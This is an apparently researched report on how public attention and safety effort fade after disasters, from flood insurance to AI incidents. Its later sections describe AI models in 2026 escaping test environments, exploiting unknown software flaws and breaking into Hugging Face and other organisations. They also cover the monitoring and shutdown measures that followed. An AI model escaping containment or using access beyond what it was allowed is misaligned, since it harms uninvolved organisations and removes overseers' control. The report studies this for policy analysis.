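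People seem to like multi-year insurance contracts in experiments. In *Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts* (Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2015), people played an online game, with significant real money at stake, in which they could insure a property against hurricanes. When both contracts were fairly priced, more than five times as many people chose the two-period contract as the one-period contract. Demand for the longer contract stayed high even when it cost 5 or 10% extra. *Framing of risk and preferences for annual and multi-year flood insurance* (2013), a survey of 1,250 households, also found that multi-year policies raised demand, but only if the contract wasn't too long, which is a reason to doubt the 20-year version.

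Habit may help too. *Demand for Multi-Year Catastrophe Insurance Contracts* (2021) reports another experiment, in which people tended to repeat their earlier choices. In a Florida experiment described in Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023), 31% of participants switched between being insured and uninsured at least once, and the rest never did. This habit would help keep people insured once they had coverage, but it would also discourage others from buying it. None of these studies followed real households through years of paying premiums without a flood.

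Insurers have less reason to offer long contracts, because they would have to set a price for ten years even though the risk may grow. An adjustable premium would solve that, but it would need to be tied to a public index of flood risk that no insurer could manipulate. Insurers can also leave the market. A private company began selling separate flood policies in the Netherlands in 2016, but they ended in 2020 when the firm carrying the risk withdrew.

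Jaffee and colleagues think the government could start a market for long-term flood insurance, as it did for long-term mortgages. American home loans usually lasted one to four years until federal agencies set up in 1933 and 1934 made longer ones standard. Jaffee and colleagues estimate that private lenders alone would have taken at least two decades longer to do this. The comparison is imperfect, because a lender can usually recover much of a bad loan by selling the house, while a flood insurer may have to pay for thousands of ruined houses at once.

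### Automatic renewal and compulsory purchase

Take-up peaks just after a flood, and Gallagher suggests that automatically renewing policies could keep it at that level. The closest experimental evidence concerns first purchases rather than renewals. In *Default options and insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,187 Dutch and British homeowners. Some were shown a home policy that included flood cover unless they removed it, while others had to add the cover. Including it raised the share who chose it by 17 to 18 percentage points in the Netherlands but had no overall effect in Britain, where floods are more common. It did raise the share among British homeowners who reported no experience of floods or flood insurance.

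Defaults may therefore work best on people with no experience of their own, and decades after a disaster that will be most people. But the choices were hypothetical, and each person made them only once. Automatic renewal would have to work every year, and in a health insurance experiment that Robinson and colleagues cite, the effect of a default wore off as people repeated the decision.

For American homeowners whose mortgages require flood insurance, renewal is already close to automatic. If the policy lapses, the lender must buy one and charge the borrower for it. For most home loans made since 2016, lenders must also collect the flood premium with the mortgage payment. GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021) tracked newly bought homes in flood zones whose buyers took out a federal policy.

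| Year the policy began | Homes still insured after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 92% | 82% | 72% |
| 2015 | 92% | 81% | – |
| 2016 | 89% | 77% | – |
| 2017 | 88% | – | – |
| 2018 | 89% | – | – |

These figures are far better than those of Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, who found that only 29 to 44% of new policies lasted five years. Much of the gap probably arises because GAO tracked addresses, so a house still counted if its next owner also bought a policy. There is no sign that collecting premiums with the mortgage helped, since slightly fewer homes kept their cover after 2016 than before. Many lenders may already have been collecting premiums this way, and some owners may have switched to private insurers, whose policies aren't in the data.

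Enforcement of the flood insurance rules is patchy. Between 2016 and 2020, regulators issued 96 fines among about 6,100 lenders. The fines came to almost $25 million, but one accounted for $18 million, and the rest averaged about $70,000. Lenders' failure to notice and replace lapsed policies was still among the most common violations the Federal Reserve found in 2024, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top-Cited Federal Reserve System Compliance Violations in 2024*.

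How long an insurance requirement lasts also depends on whether it is tied to the house or to the insurer. The share of homes with flood insurance has fallen in most states since the 2021 price reform, but not in Florida, according to Neptune Flood's *Is flood insurance mandatory*. Neptune, a private flood insurer, credits a rule that customers of Citizens, the state-backed insurer, must have flood cover. Many Floridians seem to have dropped their flood policies when they switched to another insurer and the rule stopped applying, whereas a requirement tied to the house would have stayed in force.

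### Cover that comes with home insurance

Some countries include disaster cover in ordinary home insurance, so homeowners don't have to buy it separately. Since 1982, French law has required insurers to include natural-disaster cover in every home policy, for a surcharge that is the same percentage everywhere. In New Zealand, anyone who insures a home against fire automatically gets earthquake cover from a public scheme that dates from the 1940s.

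| Place and hazard | How a home gets cover | Approximate share covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States, flood | Separate purchase | 4% of homeowners |
| California, earthquake | Separate purchase that insurers must offer | 15% of homeowners |
| Germany, flood | Optional addition to home insurance | A little over half |
| New Zealand, earthquake | Automatic with fire insurance | Over 90% |
| Britain, flood | Standard in home insurance, and needed for a mortgage | 95% |
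| Mainland France, flood and other disasters | Automatic with home insurance | Nearly all |

These countries differ in many other ways, including price, but the gaps are far larger than any spike after a disaster.

Nearly all British homes have flood cover because it comes as standard and lenders require it, not because it is popular. Robinson and Botzen (2023), in *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks*, asked 597 homeowners what they would pay for insurance against flood, fire and burglary, separately and together. British homeowners would pay less for the combined policy than for the three separate ones, and only 43% would pay a fair price for it, compared with 55% for flood cover alone.

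Many British homeowners don't seem to know they have flood insurance. In the 2021 survey, only 39% said they had it, less than half the actual rate. People who don't know they have cover are unlikely to cancel it in a dry year.

Robinson and Botzen also found that having been flooded raised what people would pay for a separate flood policy but had no detectable effect on what they would pay for a bundled one. If that holds for real purchases, demand for bundled cover should rise less after a flood and fall less as time passes.

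Bundling disaster cover with home insurance works only if people buy home insurance. In France's overseas territories, where hurricanes are a serious danger, about half of households have none, so they have no disaster cover either.

Germany has been debating a move in this direction since the floods of July 2021, which killed more than 180 people there. Its states repeatedly called for compulsory cover. In April 2025 the parties forming the new federal government agreed that every new home policy should include flood and other natural-hazard cover, and that insurers should add it to existing policies from a set date. They left open whether owners could opt out. Robinson and colleagues' results suggest that an opt-out would reduce coverage only slightly among people who have never been flooded, at least at first.

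The German state of Baden-Württemberg required owners to insure buildings against natural hazards until 1994. Three decades later, about 94% of homes there still had this insurance, far above the national rate. Owners mostly kept the policies they had, though low prices probably helped.

### Monuments and stories

Before insurance and flood maps, people relied on memory to decide where it was safe to live. Fanta and colleagues (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in the basin of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. For about a generation after each of the seven extreme floods in that period, people founded new settlements in safer places. The next generation built closer to the river again. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory depended on living witnesses.

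A generation is much longer than the nine years that insurance take-up stays higher after a flood in the United States. But founding a village is a single decision, and the study shows only where new settlements were built, not whether existing villages moved. Later founders may also have known about the flood and still chosen a lower site because they needed water, trade or a mill.

Japan's northeastern coast has hundreds of stones that mark past tsunamis. The best known, in the hamlet of Aneyoshi, has an inscription warning people not to build below it. Residents obeyed, and the tsunami of March 2011 stopped short of their houses. Aneyoshi is famous because its warning worked, but many other villages on that coast moved uphill after the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 and gradually returned to the shore to be near the fishing.

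Communities can remember a protective lesson for longer when following it takes little effort. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, families passed down stories and songs about a tsunami in 1907, telling children to run to the hills if the sea drew back after an earthquake. When the Indian Ocean tsunami struck in 2004, no witness could still have remembered 1907 well, yet only seven of about 78,000 islanders died. People need to run uphill only when a tsunami threatens, whereas a fisherman who lives on high ground has a longer walk every morning.

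A levee might also remind people of the flood risk. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that among households outside flood zones, those in the areas that include land behind levees kept their flood insurance somewhat longer. But insurance is cheaper in those areas, which may fully explain the difference.

### What locking in costs

People who buy flood insurance in the first months after a flood may do so out of exaggerated fear. Gallagher thinks that holding take-up at its peak would probably benefit homeowners on balance, but some would have to keep more insurance than they need, at a price well above their expected claims.

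Compulsory insurance can also be poorly targeted. GAO found that the maps that determine who must buy flood insurance may be out of date and may leave out flooding from heavy rain. Costly insurance may have pushed poorer households out of the official flood zones into neighboring areas that still flood, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Potential Flood Map Inaccuracies in the Fed's Second District*. A related Liberty Street Economics study found that the requirement to buy insurance can make it harder for low-income borrowers to get a mortgage. In France, by contrast, owners pay the same percentage surcharge whether their house is beside a river or on a hill, so they have little reason to build somewhere safer.

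When a requirement is removed, other safeguards may not replace it for long. A Federal Reserve (2025) study found that when new maps took homes out of the flood zone, banks charged about 0.06 percentage points more on mortgages there and seem to have asked for larger down payments. Both effects disappeared in under two years. The study suggests that banks may have learned more about the true risk, so this may not be another case of forgetting.

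Rules written soon after a disaster are especially likely to contain errors. California's legislators quickly repealed their underfunded scheme for earthquake deductibles, but an equally flawed scheme would probably have been much harder to repeal after 30 years.

### Review clauses and expiry dates

A rule with a review clause is re-examined on a schedule but stays in force unless legislators change it, whereas a rule with an expiry date ends unless they renew it. The difference matters most once memory has faded, because people who want to keep an expiring rule must then get it renewed when they have the least public support.

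Periodic renewal has worked badly for the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP). Its authority to sell new policies expires unless Congress renews it. Each renewal should be a chance to fix the program, but between the end of fiscal 2017 and July 2021, Congress passed 16 short-term renewals and no comprehensive reform. In autumn 2025 the authority lapsed for 43 days during a government shutdown, the longest gap in the program's history, according to Cotality's *The 43-Day Stress Test*. A lapse can also suspend the legal requirement to buy flood insurance, because the insurance isn't available.

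Expiry dates worked better for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from future attacks, at first only until the end of 2005. It renewed the program in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, shifting more of the cost to insurers over time. The program survived because insurers, banks and property developers all wanted it and were organized enough to press for it, whereas homeowners at risk of flooding have no comparable lobby.

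An expiry date suits a hurried measure with powerful beneficiaries, because they will make sure legislators don't forget it. Protection that benefits many people who rarely think about it is better suited to a review clause, like the regular testing of Dutch dikes. But a review achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. FEMA sent Congress a report in April 2024 on how newer risk data could determine who must buy flood insurance. By February 2026, GAO had recorded no legislative action on the question.

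## What has happened to attention and safety effort after AI incidents so far?

The clearest case so far is from July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nearly five months later, officials are still investigating and OpenAI has made costly changes, but most of the response is voluntary and general opinion of AI has hardly moved. Five months is too short to observe a decay that takes years. Flood insurance take-up, for example, peaks about a year after a flood, so a five-month study would end before the peak.

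### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards on its models to measure how well they could break into software. The models got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, but it did not yet know whose models were responsible.

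The models reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the AI models it hosts for the public. Because the known damage was limited, the incident was close to a near miss. In experiments, near misses can either reassure people or alarm them.

### The response from July to December

On July 21 OpenAI announced that the models were its own. In that first account, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said it was tightening controls on its systems, even though this would slow its research. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president dodged questions about the incident at a press event. On July 25 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face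 CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

A bill proposed in Washington by early August would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off an AI model during a "loss-of-control scenario". Delangue wanted companies to have to report attacks by AI agents publicly but stopped short of supporting the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

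OpenAI published its full report on August 26. By then it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from scores on practice tasks, for the latest models it planned to release. It had also moved staff to security and safety work and was using much more computing power to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Some research was already resuming under the new controls, but the largest planned training run was still on hold.

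More disclosures followed in September, including one about a breach of an Australian government website. On September 26, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. Two days later, it delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had safety concerns.

On September 29, AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments with President Trump. The White House said on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

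By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general were investigating the incident, as Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were investigating it too.

| Response | When | What kind of response it is |
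|---|---|---|
| Delangue's request for $100 million of computing power | July | Talk |
| Bill to give Homeland Security a shutdown power | August | Talk, unless Congress passes it |
| OpenAI's extra monitoring and safety staff | By August | Money, but OpenAI has not said how much |
| OpenAI's training pauses and delayed model | Summer and September | Voluntary action |
| White House accord | September | Voluntary promise with deadlines |
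| Federal and state inquiries | By November | Use of existing law |

None of these responses is a new binding law. The inquiries come closest because they rest on existing laws. For example, California's attorney general has served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the company can't ignore. But an inquiry can end without changing anything.

OpenAI described the cost of its own measures, and the delays they caused to its research, as significant, but gave no dollar figures. Without rough totals like those JPMorgan and Equifax published after their breaches, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI's safety effort is fading. There also seems to be no public record of how many companies insure themselves against AI failures, so insurance uptake, the most informative measure for floods, isn't available here.

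### Why attention did not simply fade

Apparently no one has published a count of news stories or internet searches that would show how fast interest in the Hugging Face incident declined. AP's list of notable events since the incident, Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), is a rough substitute. The September 30 version has two entries for July, one for August and four for September. AP was still publishing the timeline on October 23, three months after OpenAI's announcement.

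The list suggests that attention dipped in August and revived in September. However, it leaves out OpenAI's August report, and a reporter's choice of events does not measure what the public noticed.

| Disclosed | Company | What its models did | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | Broke into three organizations during tests | Not given |
| August 5 | Meta | Broke into another company during a test | Not given |
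| September 18 | Google | Broke into three companies during a test | May |
| September 24 | OpenAI | Got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Used several US government websites in unexpected ways | Not given |

At least two of these incidents happened before the one at Hugging Face but became news months later, because companies searched their records or somebody asked. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and Google disclosed its own after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. The Medicare portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said nobody's personal information had been exposed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

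Unlike a flood, which everyone in a town can see, an AI incident inside a company's test system may stay unknown until someone looks for it. One alarming case can lead companies to look harder, which uncovers more cases and keeps the subject in the news. If companies stop reviewing old test runs, reported incidents could fall even if the models behave no better.

The repeated disclosures also make any later decline harder to measure. Several events overlap, so an event study would have no single starting date. People everywhere could read about them, so there is no obvious unaffected comparison group, like a nearby town that stayed dry during a flood.

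Even if someone published search data, readers would have to interpret them carefully. In 2025, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped in early June and fell abruptly at the start of August, with no obvious incident behind either change. The Hugging Face incident might therefore not explain all of any similar jump in July 2026.

### Polls before and after July

Showing a spike in public concern requires asking the same question before and after the incident. Quinnipiac University did this when it asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed. The 11-point rise therefore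 came before the incident, and there was no further rise after it.

A monthly comparison shows slightly more movement. In September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). That was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. But the September poll has a margin of error of three points, and if the August poll was about as large, the margin on the change is about four, so the rise could easily be chance. In June, 35% had called AI's impact negative, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. If the wording was the same, negative opinion rose by only one point between June and August, the period that includes the incident.

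YouGov reported a stronger trend in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21. In that poll, 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The pollsters don't entirely agree on the trend, but none of these results looks like the sharp jump in insurance purchases after a flood.

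Comparing polls from different organizations can mislead. In May, 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say AI development moving too fast* (2026). In October the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Differences in the polls' wording or in whom they reached are a more likely explanation for the gap than the incident having reassured people.

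Questions about extinction are just as sensitive to wording. YouGov's *More expect AI to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that around the start of June, most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, so both results could have been true on the same day. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds that wording matters, but negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them. This is good evidence that concern is high, but not that the incident raised it.

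The change may be small partly because these questions cover everything people dislike about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young adults' growing concern to jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about the same share said so about keeping AI under human control. Someone who had already given the most negative answer because AI might take their job could not give a more negative one after July.

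Even after a summer of news about AI agents, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about agents acting on their own. A question about losing control of AI, asked in the same words before and after July, might still show a spike that the general questions don't show.

A brief spike in July could also have disappeared by September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has a good baseline for measuring the longer effect, because it asked the same core questions in February and March and again from June 16 to July 19, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second survey closed two days before OpenAI said its models were responsible for the intrusion, but three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the center repeats the questions in 2027 and 2028, the results could show whether opinion changed and whether the change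 lasted.

The September polls show strong support for action. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Reuters found that 55% thought slowing AI would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Without answers to the same questions from before July, we can't tell how much of this support is new. Expressing support in a poll is also free, unlike buying flood insurance.

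### Was it a warning shot?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable AI agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody asked for. In late July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to face what the incident implied. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* shows how quickly the discussion became an argument about what the incident had proved, even among people who work on AI.

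Nguyen and colleagues consider the incident an ordinary failure of security and management. They count 64 days between May 26, when an OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and July 29, when the company found the last of the research models still running. In late June, staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. After a more serious alert in early July, OpenAI made partial fixes and restarted the tests, and the breach of Hugging Face followed within days. This resembles NASA's handling of the foam strikes before the loss of Columbia.

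OpenAI's own findings partly support this criticism. The monitoring it uses elsewhere was not running on these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that it runs with its models in ChatGPT.

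But the same findings show how much depended on those safeguards. Without them, the models found previously unknown software flaws and exploited them against a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI expects other developers, including those that release their models openly, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and some may monitor their models less carefully. The incident can therefore have been both preventable and a sign of a larger danger.

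Several companies reported breaches within two months, but some of the breaches may share a cause, so the later disclosures are weaker evidence of a general problem than independent breaches would be. The same outside firm, Irregular, was running the tests in the Meta and Google cases. Irregular also said that Meta's incident came from a problem with the test setup that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

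Companies also have an interest in how people describe these events, because a story about models too powerful to contain advertises the models. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's first announcement was more publicity than admission of fault (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Nguyen and colleagues worry more about the legal effect, because investigators who start by asking why a "rogue" model misbehaved may overlook the managers who decided to restart the tests. They also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If it fired them for that reason, other employees would be less likely to report the next warning sign.

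Outsiders can't easily settle the argument, because almost everything known about the incident comes from a few accounts, two of them OpenAI's own. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on how the models behaved, but it did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

If the cause was a badly secured test system, OpenAI can repair it and then reasonably let spending fall back to normal. If the cause is that models are becoming harder to contain, the work has to continue as they improve, and a later drop in spending would be dangerous.

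There is little sign that the incident reduced commercial interest in AI. By November, the chipmaker Nvidia had announced that it would buy Hugging Face. Demand for AI agents doesn't seem to have fallen either, although good figures since July are lacking.

### The alarm of 2023

An earlier wave of concern began with the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 rather than with an accident. The following March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. In a May 2023 poll, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

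Governments responded quickly. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models.

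By the Paris summit in February 2025, 15 months after Bletchley, the emphasis had shifted away from safety. The organizers called it the AI Action Summit, and much of the discussion was about investment. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. President Trump had revoked Biden's order the month before. As with offshore drilling and the rules for software suppliers, the American reversal followed a change of president.

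Public concern followed a different course. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, which cites the Pew Research Center. When Pew asked again in late June 2026, just before the Hugging Face incident, the share was still 52%, according to Knight's *Pew survey*. People kept using AI and reading about it throughout those years, so they were constantly reminded of it, unlike a family that goes six years without another flood.

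Governments lost interest in AI safety while the public stayed worried, so fading public memory alone doesn't explain the change well. Competition with China, the hope of economic growth and the 2024 election are more likely reasons for the shift in American policy.

Some of what governments set up in 2023 also survived. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but kept it open. In July 2026, OpenAI cited the institute's tests when it explained how capable its models had become.

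## How long would attention and safety investment last after a serious AI incident?

After a serious AI incident, most of the news attention would probably be gone within weeks, and half of the extra company spending would probably be gone within one to four years. Increases in government budgets should last longer. New laws and institutions could last for decades, though some would not outlast the next change of government. These forecasts are based on what happened after floods, data breaches and other disasters, because no AI incident happened long enough ago to show the long-term pattern.

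A serious incident here means one in which an AI system visibly kills people or does billions of dollars of damage, and most people accept that AI caused it. The Hugging Face breach was much smaller.

Some alarming incidents produce no spike. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several from before the Hugging Face breach. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages, but according to the essay, little urgency remained a month later. Over that winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, and hardly anyone outside cybersecurity noticed. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face breach in July drew attention partly because OpenAI itself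 stressed that it mattered. This is one observer's impression, but if it is right, AI companies have considerable influence over whether a spike starts.

### A forecast by kind of response

The ranges below assume that one serious incident causes a spike and that no others follow soon afterward. They are judgments, not statistical estimates, and perhaps a third of real outcomes would fall outside them.

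| Response | How long it would last | Main cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and online attention | Most gone in 1 to 6 weeks | Air crashes, hurricanes, terrorist attacks | Fairly high |
| Voluntary company spending | Half gone in 1 to 4 years | Companies near hurricanes, coal mines, JPMorgan | Moderate |
| Government budgets | Half gone in 4 to 15 years, after inflation | US health grants, Project Impact | Low |
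| Executive orders and agency rules | First major weakening in 1 to 5 years | Biden's AI order, software suppliers, offshore drilling | Moderate |
| Laws | First major weakening in 5 to 20 years | Dodd-Frank, Glass-Steagall | Low |
| New institutions | Closed within 5 years, or still open after 20 | INPO, Cyber Safety Review Board | Low |

The evidence is best for attention. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, counted daily views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after earthquakes, air crashes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. Their model adds a fast decline to a slow one:

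$S(t) = C_1 e^{-\beta t} + C_2 t^{-\alpha}$

$S(t)$ is the number of views $t$ days after the peak, as a share of the peak, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the size of each part. $\beta$ was about 0.4 for every kind of event, so the fast part halves in less than two days. The slow part becomes larger than the fast part after 10 or 11 days. By then, daily views are down to about 3% of the peak if the fast part made up nearly all of the peak. $\alpha$ was typically about 0.3, so the slow part halves between day 10 and day 100. A few people keep reading for a long time, but some of them would have looked at the page anyway.

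A higher death toll doesn't seem to slow the early decline in attention. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) found that interest in air crashes fell at the same rate however many people died. What happens afterward may matter more. In *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020), most hurricane hashtags lost half their volume in a day or two, but the most discussed storms also had a slower decline that lasted weeks. It was slowest for Hurricane Maria, possibly because the crisis in Puerto Rico continued. *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"* (2022) found that attention to the 2016 Brussels and 2017 London Bridge attacks was back near its earlier level in three weeks, while attention to the 2015 Paris attacks rose again at that point. An AI incident followed by investigations and new disclosures could therefore stay in the news for months.

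General worry about AI is different from attention to an incident. By one measure, worry was the same in June 2026 as in 2023, so it might not rise or fall much after an incident.

For company spending, the low end of the range comes from the coal mines and the companies near hurricanes, where the response lasted no more than about two years. JPMorgan's security budget stayed above its likely earlier path for longer. AI companies' most important safety measures may decay like insurance policies, because companies have to keep paying for them. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, uses computing power every day that a company could use to train its next model. A properly isolated test system costs less to keep than to build, so it should outlast the monitoring.

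Government money has fallen more slowly. At the rate they declined up to 2016, the US public-health grants would take about 15 years to lose half their value, and the hospital grants about nine. But few AI safety programs have as many defenders as those grants, and Project Impact, which had little local support, ended after four years.

How long executive orders and agency rules last depends largely on who is president. Biden's AI order lasted 15 months. Laws are harder to undo, as Dodd-Frank and Glass-Steagall suggest. They lasted about eight and 50 years, respectively, before they were weakened. The estimated range for an AI law starts lower because the technology changes so fast. A law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power could soon miss dangerous models trained with less, even if nobody wanted to weaken it.

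New institutions have tended either to close early or to last for decades. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) includes an example that lasted. In 1971 and 1972, Americans learned that researchers had deliberately infected children in a New York institution with hepatitis and had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, which led to review boards for human research at federally funded institutions. The boards still exist, and institutions that want federal research money have a strong reason to keep them. AI Impacts mostly collected events that had led to important policies, so its list can't show how often a scandal leads to no lasting change.

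### If incidents keep happening

AI companies reported several breaches within weeks in 2026, so a forecast for a single incident may be the wrong one. In a simple model, each incident adds one unit of concern, and a share $s$ of all concern survives each year. If an incident happens every $T$ years, the level just after each one settles at

$C = 1 + s^T C \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = \frac{1}{1 - s^T}$

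and then falls to $s^T C$ just before the next.

If 70% of the spike in attention and safety investment after a single serious AI incident survived each year, 34% would be left after three years. This rate is close to that of flood insurance, where holders renewed 73 to 78% of new policies after a year. At 70% a year, Gallagher's 9% peak would shrink to about 0.5% after eight years, which would be hard to detect.

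| Time between incidents | Concern just after each | Just before the next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.33 | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| 2 years | 1.96 | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| 4 years | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 8 years | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

With an incident every four years, concern swings widely because most of each spike fades before the next. If incidents happen every year, concern builds up until it no longer falls below twice the size of a single spike. The fifth yearly incident brings it to 2.77 times that size.

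High concern doesn't guarantee action. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, Parekh (2026) wrote in late September that AI incidents had increased sharply while governments were mostly debating, drafting and waiting. Slow negotiations are a particular problem if incidents are rare. The pandemic agreement took more than five years to adopt, and after five years only 17% of the spike from a single incident would remain.

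The model assumes that the tenth incident alarms people as much as the first. If people became used to incidents, and each one after the first added only half a unit, yearly incidents would bring concern to 1.67 instead of 3.33. With an incident every four years, concern would swing between 0.66 and 0.16.

Habituation might also grow with each incident. If incidents happen yearly and each adds 20% less concern than the one before, concern peaks at about 1.7 after the third and fourth, then declines even though the incidents continue. Just after the tenth, concern is 0.79, lower than after the first.

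The evidence on habituation is mixed. Homeowners bought about as much extra insurance after a second flood as after a first, but company managers stopped reacting after the second nearby hurricane. AI incidents may also become more serious. If each were 25% more alarming than the last, the increase would cancel the 20% loss from habituation.

### Why AI may not behave like a flood

AI models improve within months, much faster than the danger from a river changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that models' time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best public models reach about 27 hours. If the trend continued for three years, the time horizon would double ten more times, to nearly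 14 years of full-time work.

The doubling rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that no variation of the method changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, so there would still be nine to eleven doublings in three years. The horizons were less certain, because a plausible error in the human task times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

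It is less clear how well these tasks represent ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October. These differences are a good reason not to assume that models will soon do a person's whole job, but they are less reassuring about accidents, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were only taking a test.

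Fast progress makes it more reasonable to discount old evidence. Three years after an incident, a company could truthfully say it had retired the model responsible. But the models now in use would be more capable than the retired one, so the old incident may understate today's risk, whereas a flood from decades ago may overstate it if the town has since built a levee. Level safety spending could also cover less of the risk each year, like Dutch dikes that kept their height while the property behind them grew in value. The shortfall is impossible to calculate because nobody knows how danger changes as models' time horizons grow.

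AI safety also depends on far fewer decision-makers than flood insurance does. Flood insurance take-up reflects the choices of many households, so it declines smoothly. Six companies agreed to the White House deadlines for audits and safety teams, and if one of them dropped its measures, a large part of the protection could disappear within a week. But a small group is easier to organize, as the nuclear companies' long support for INPO suggests.

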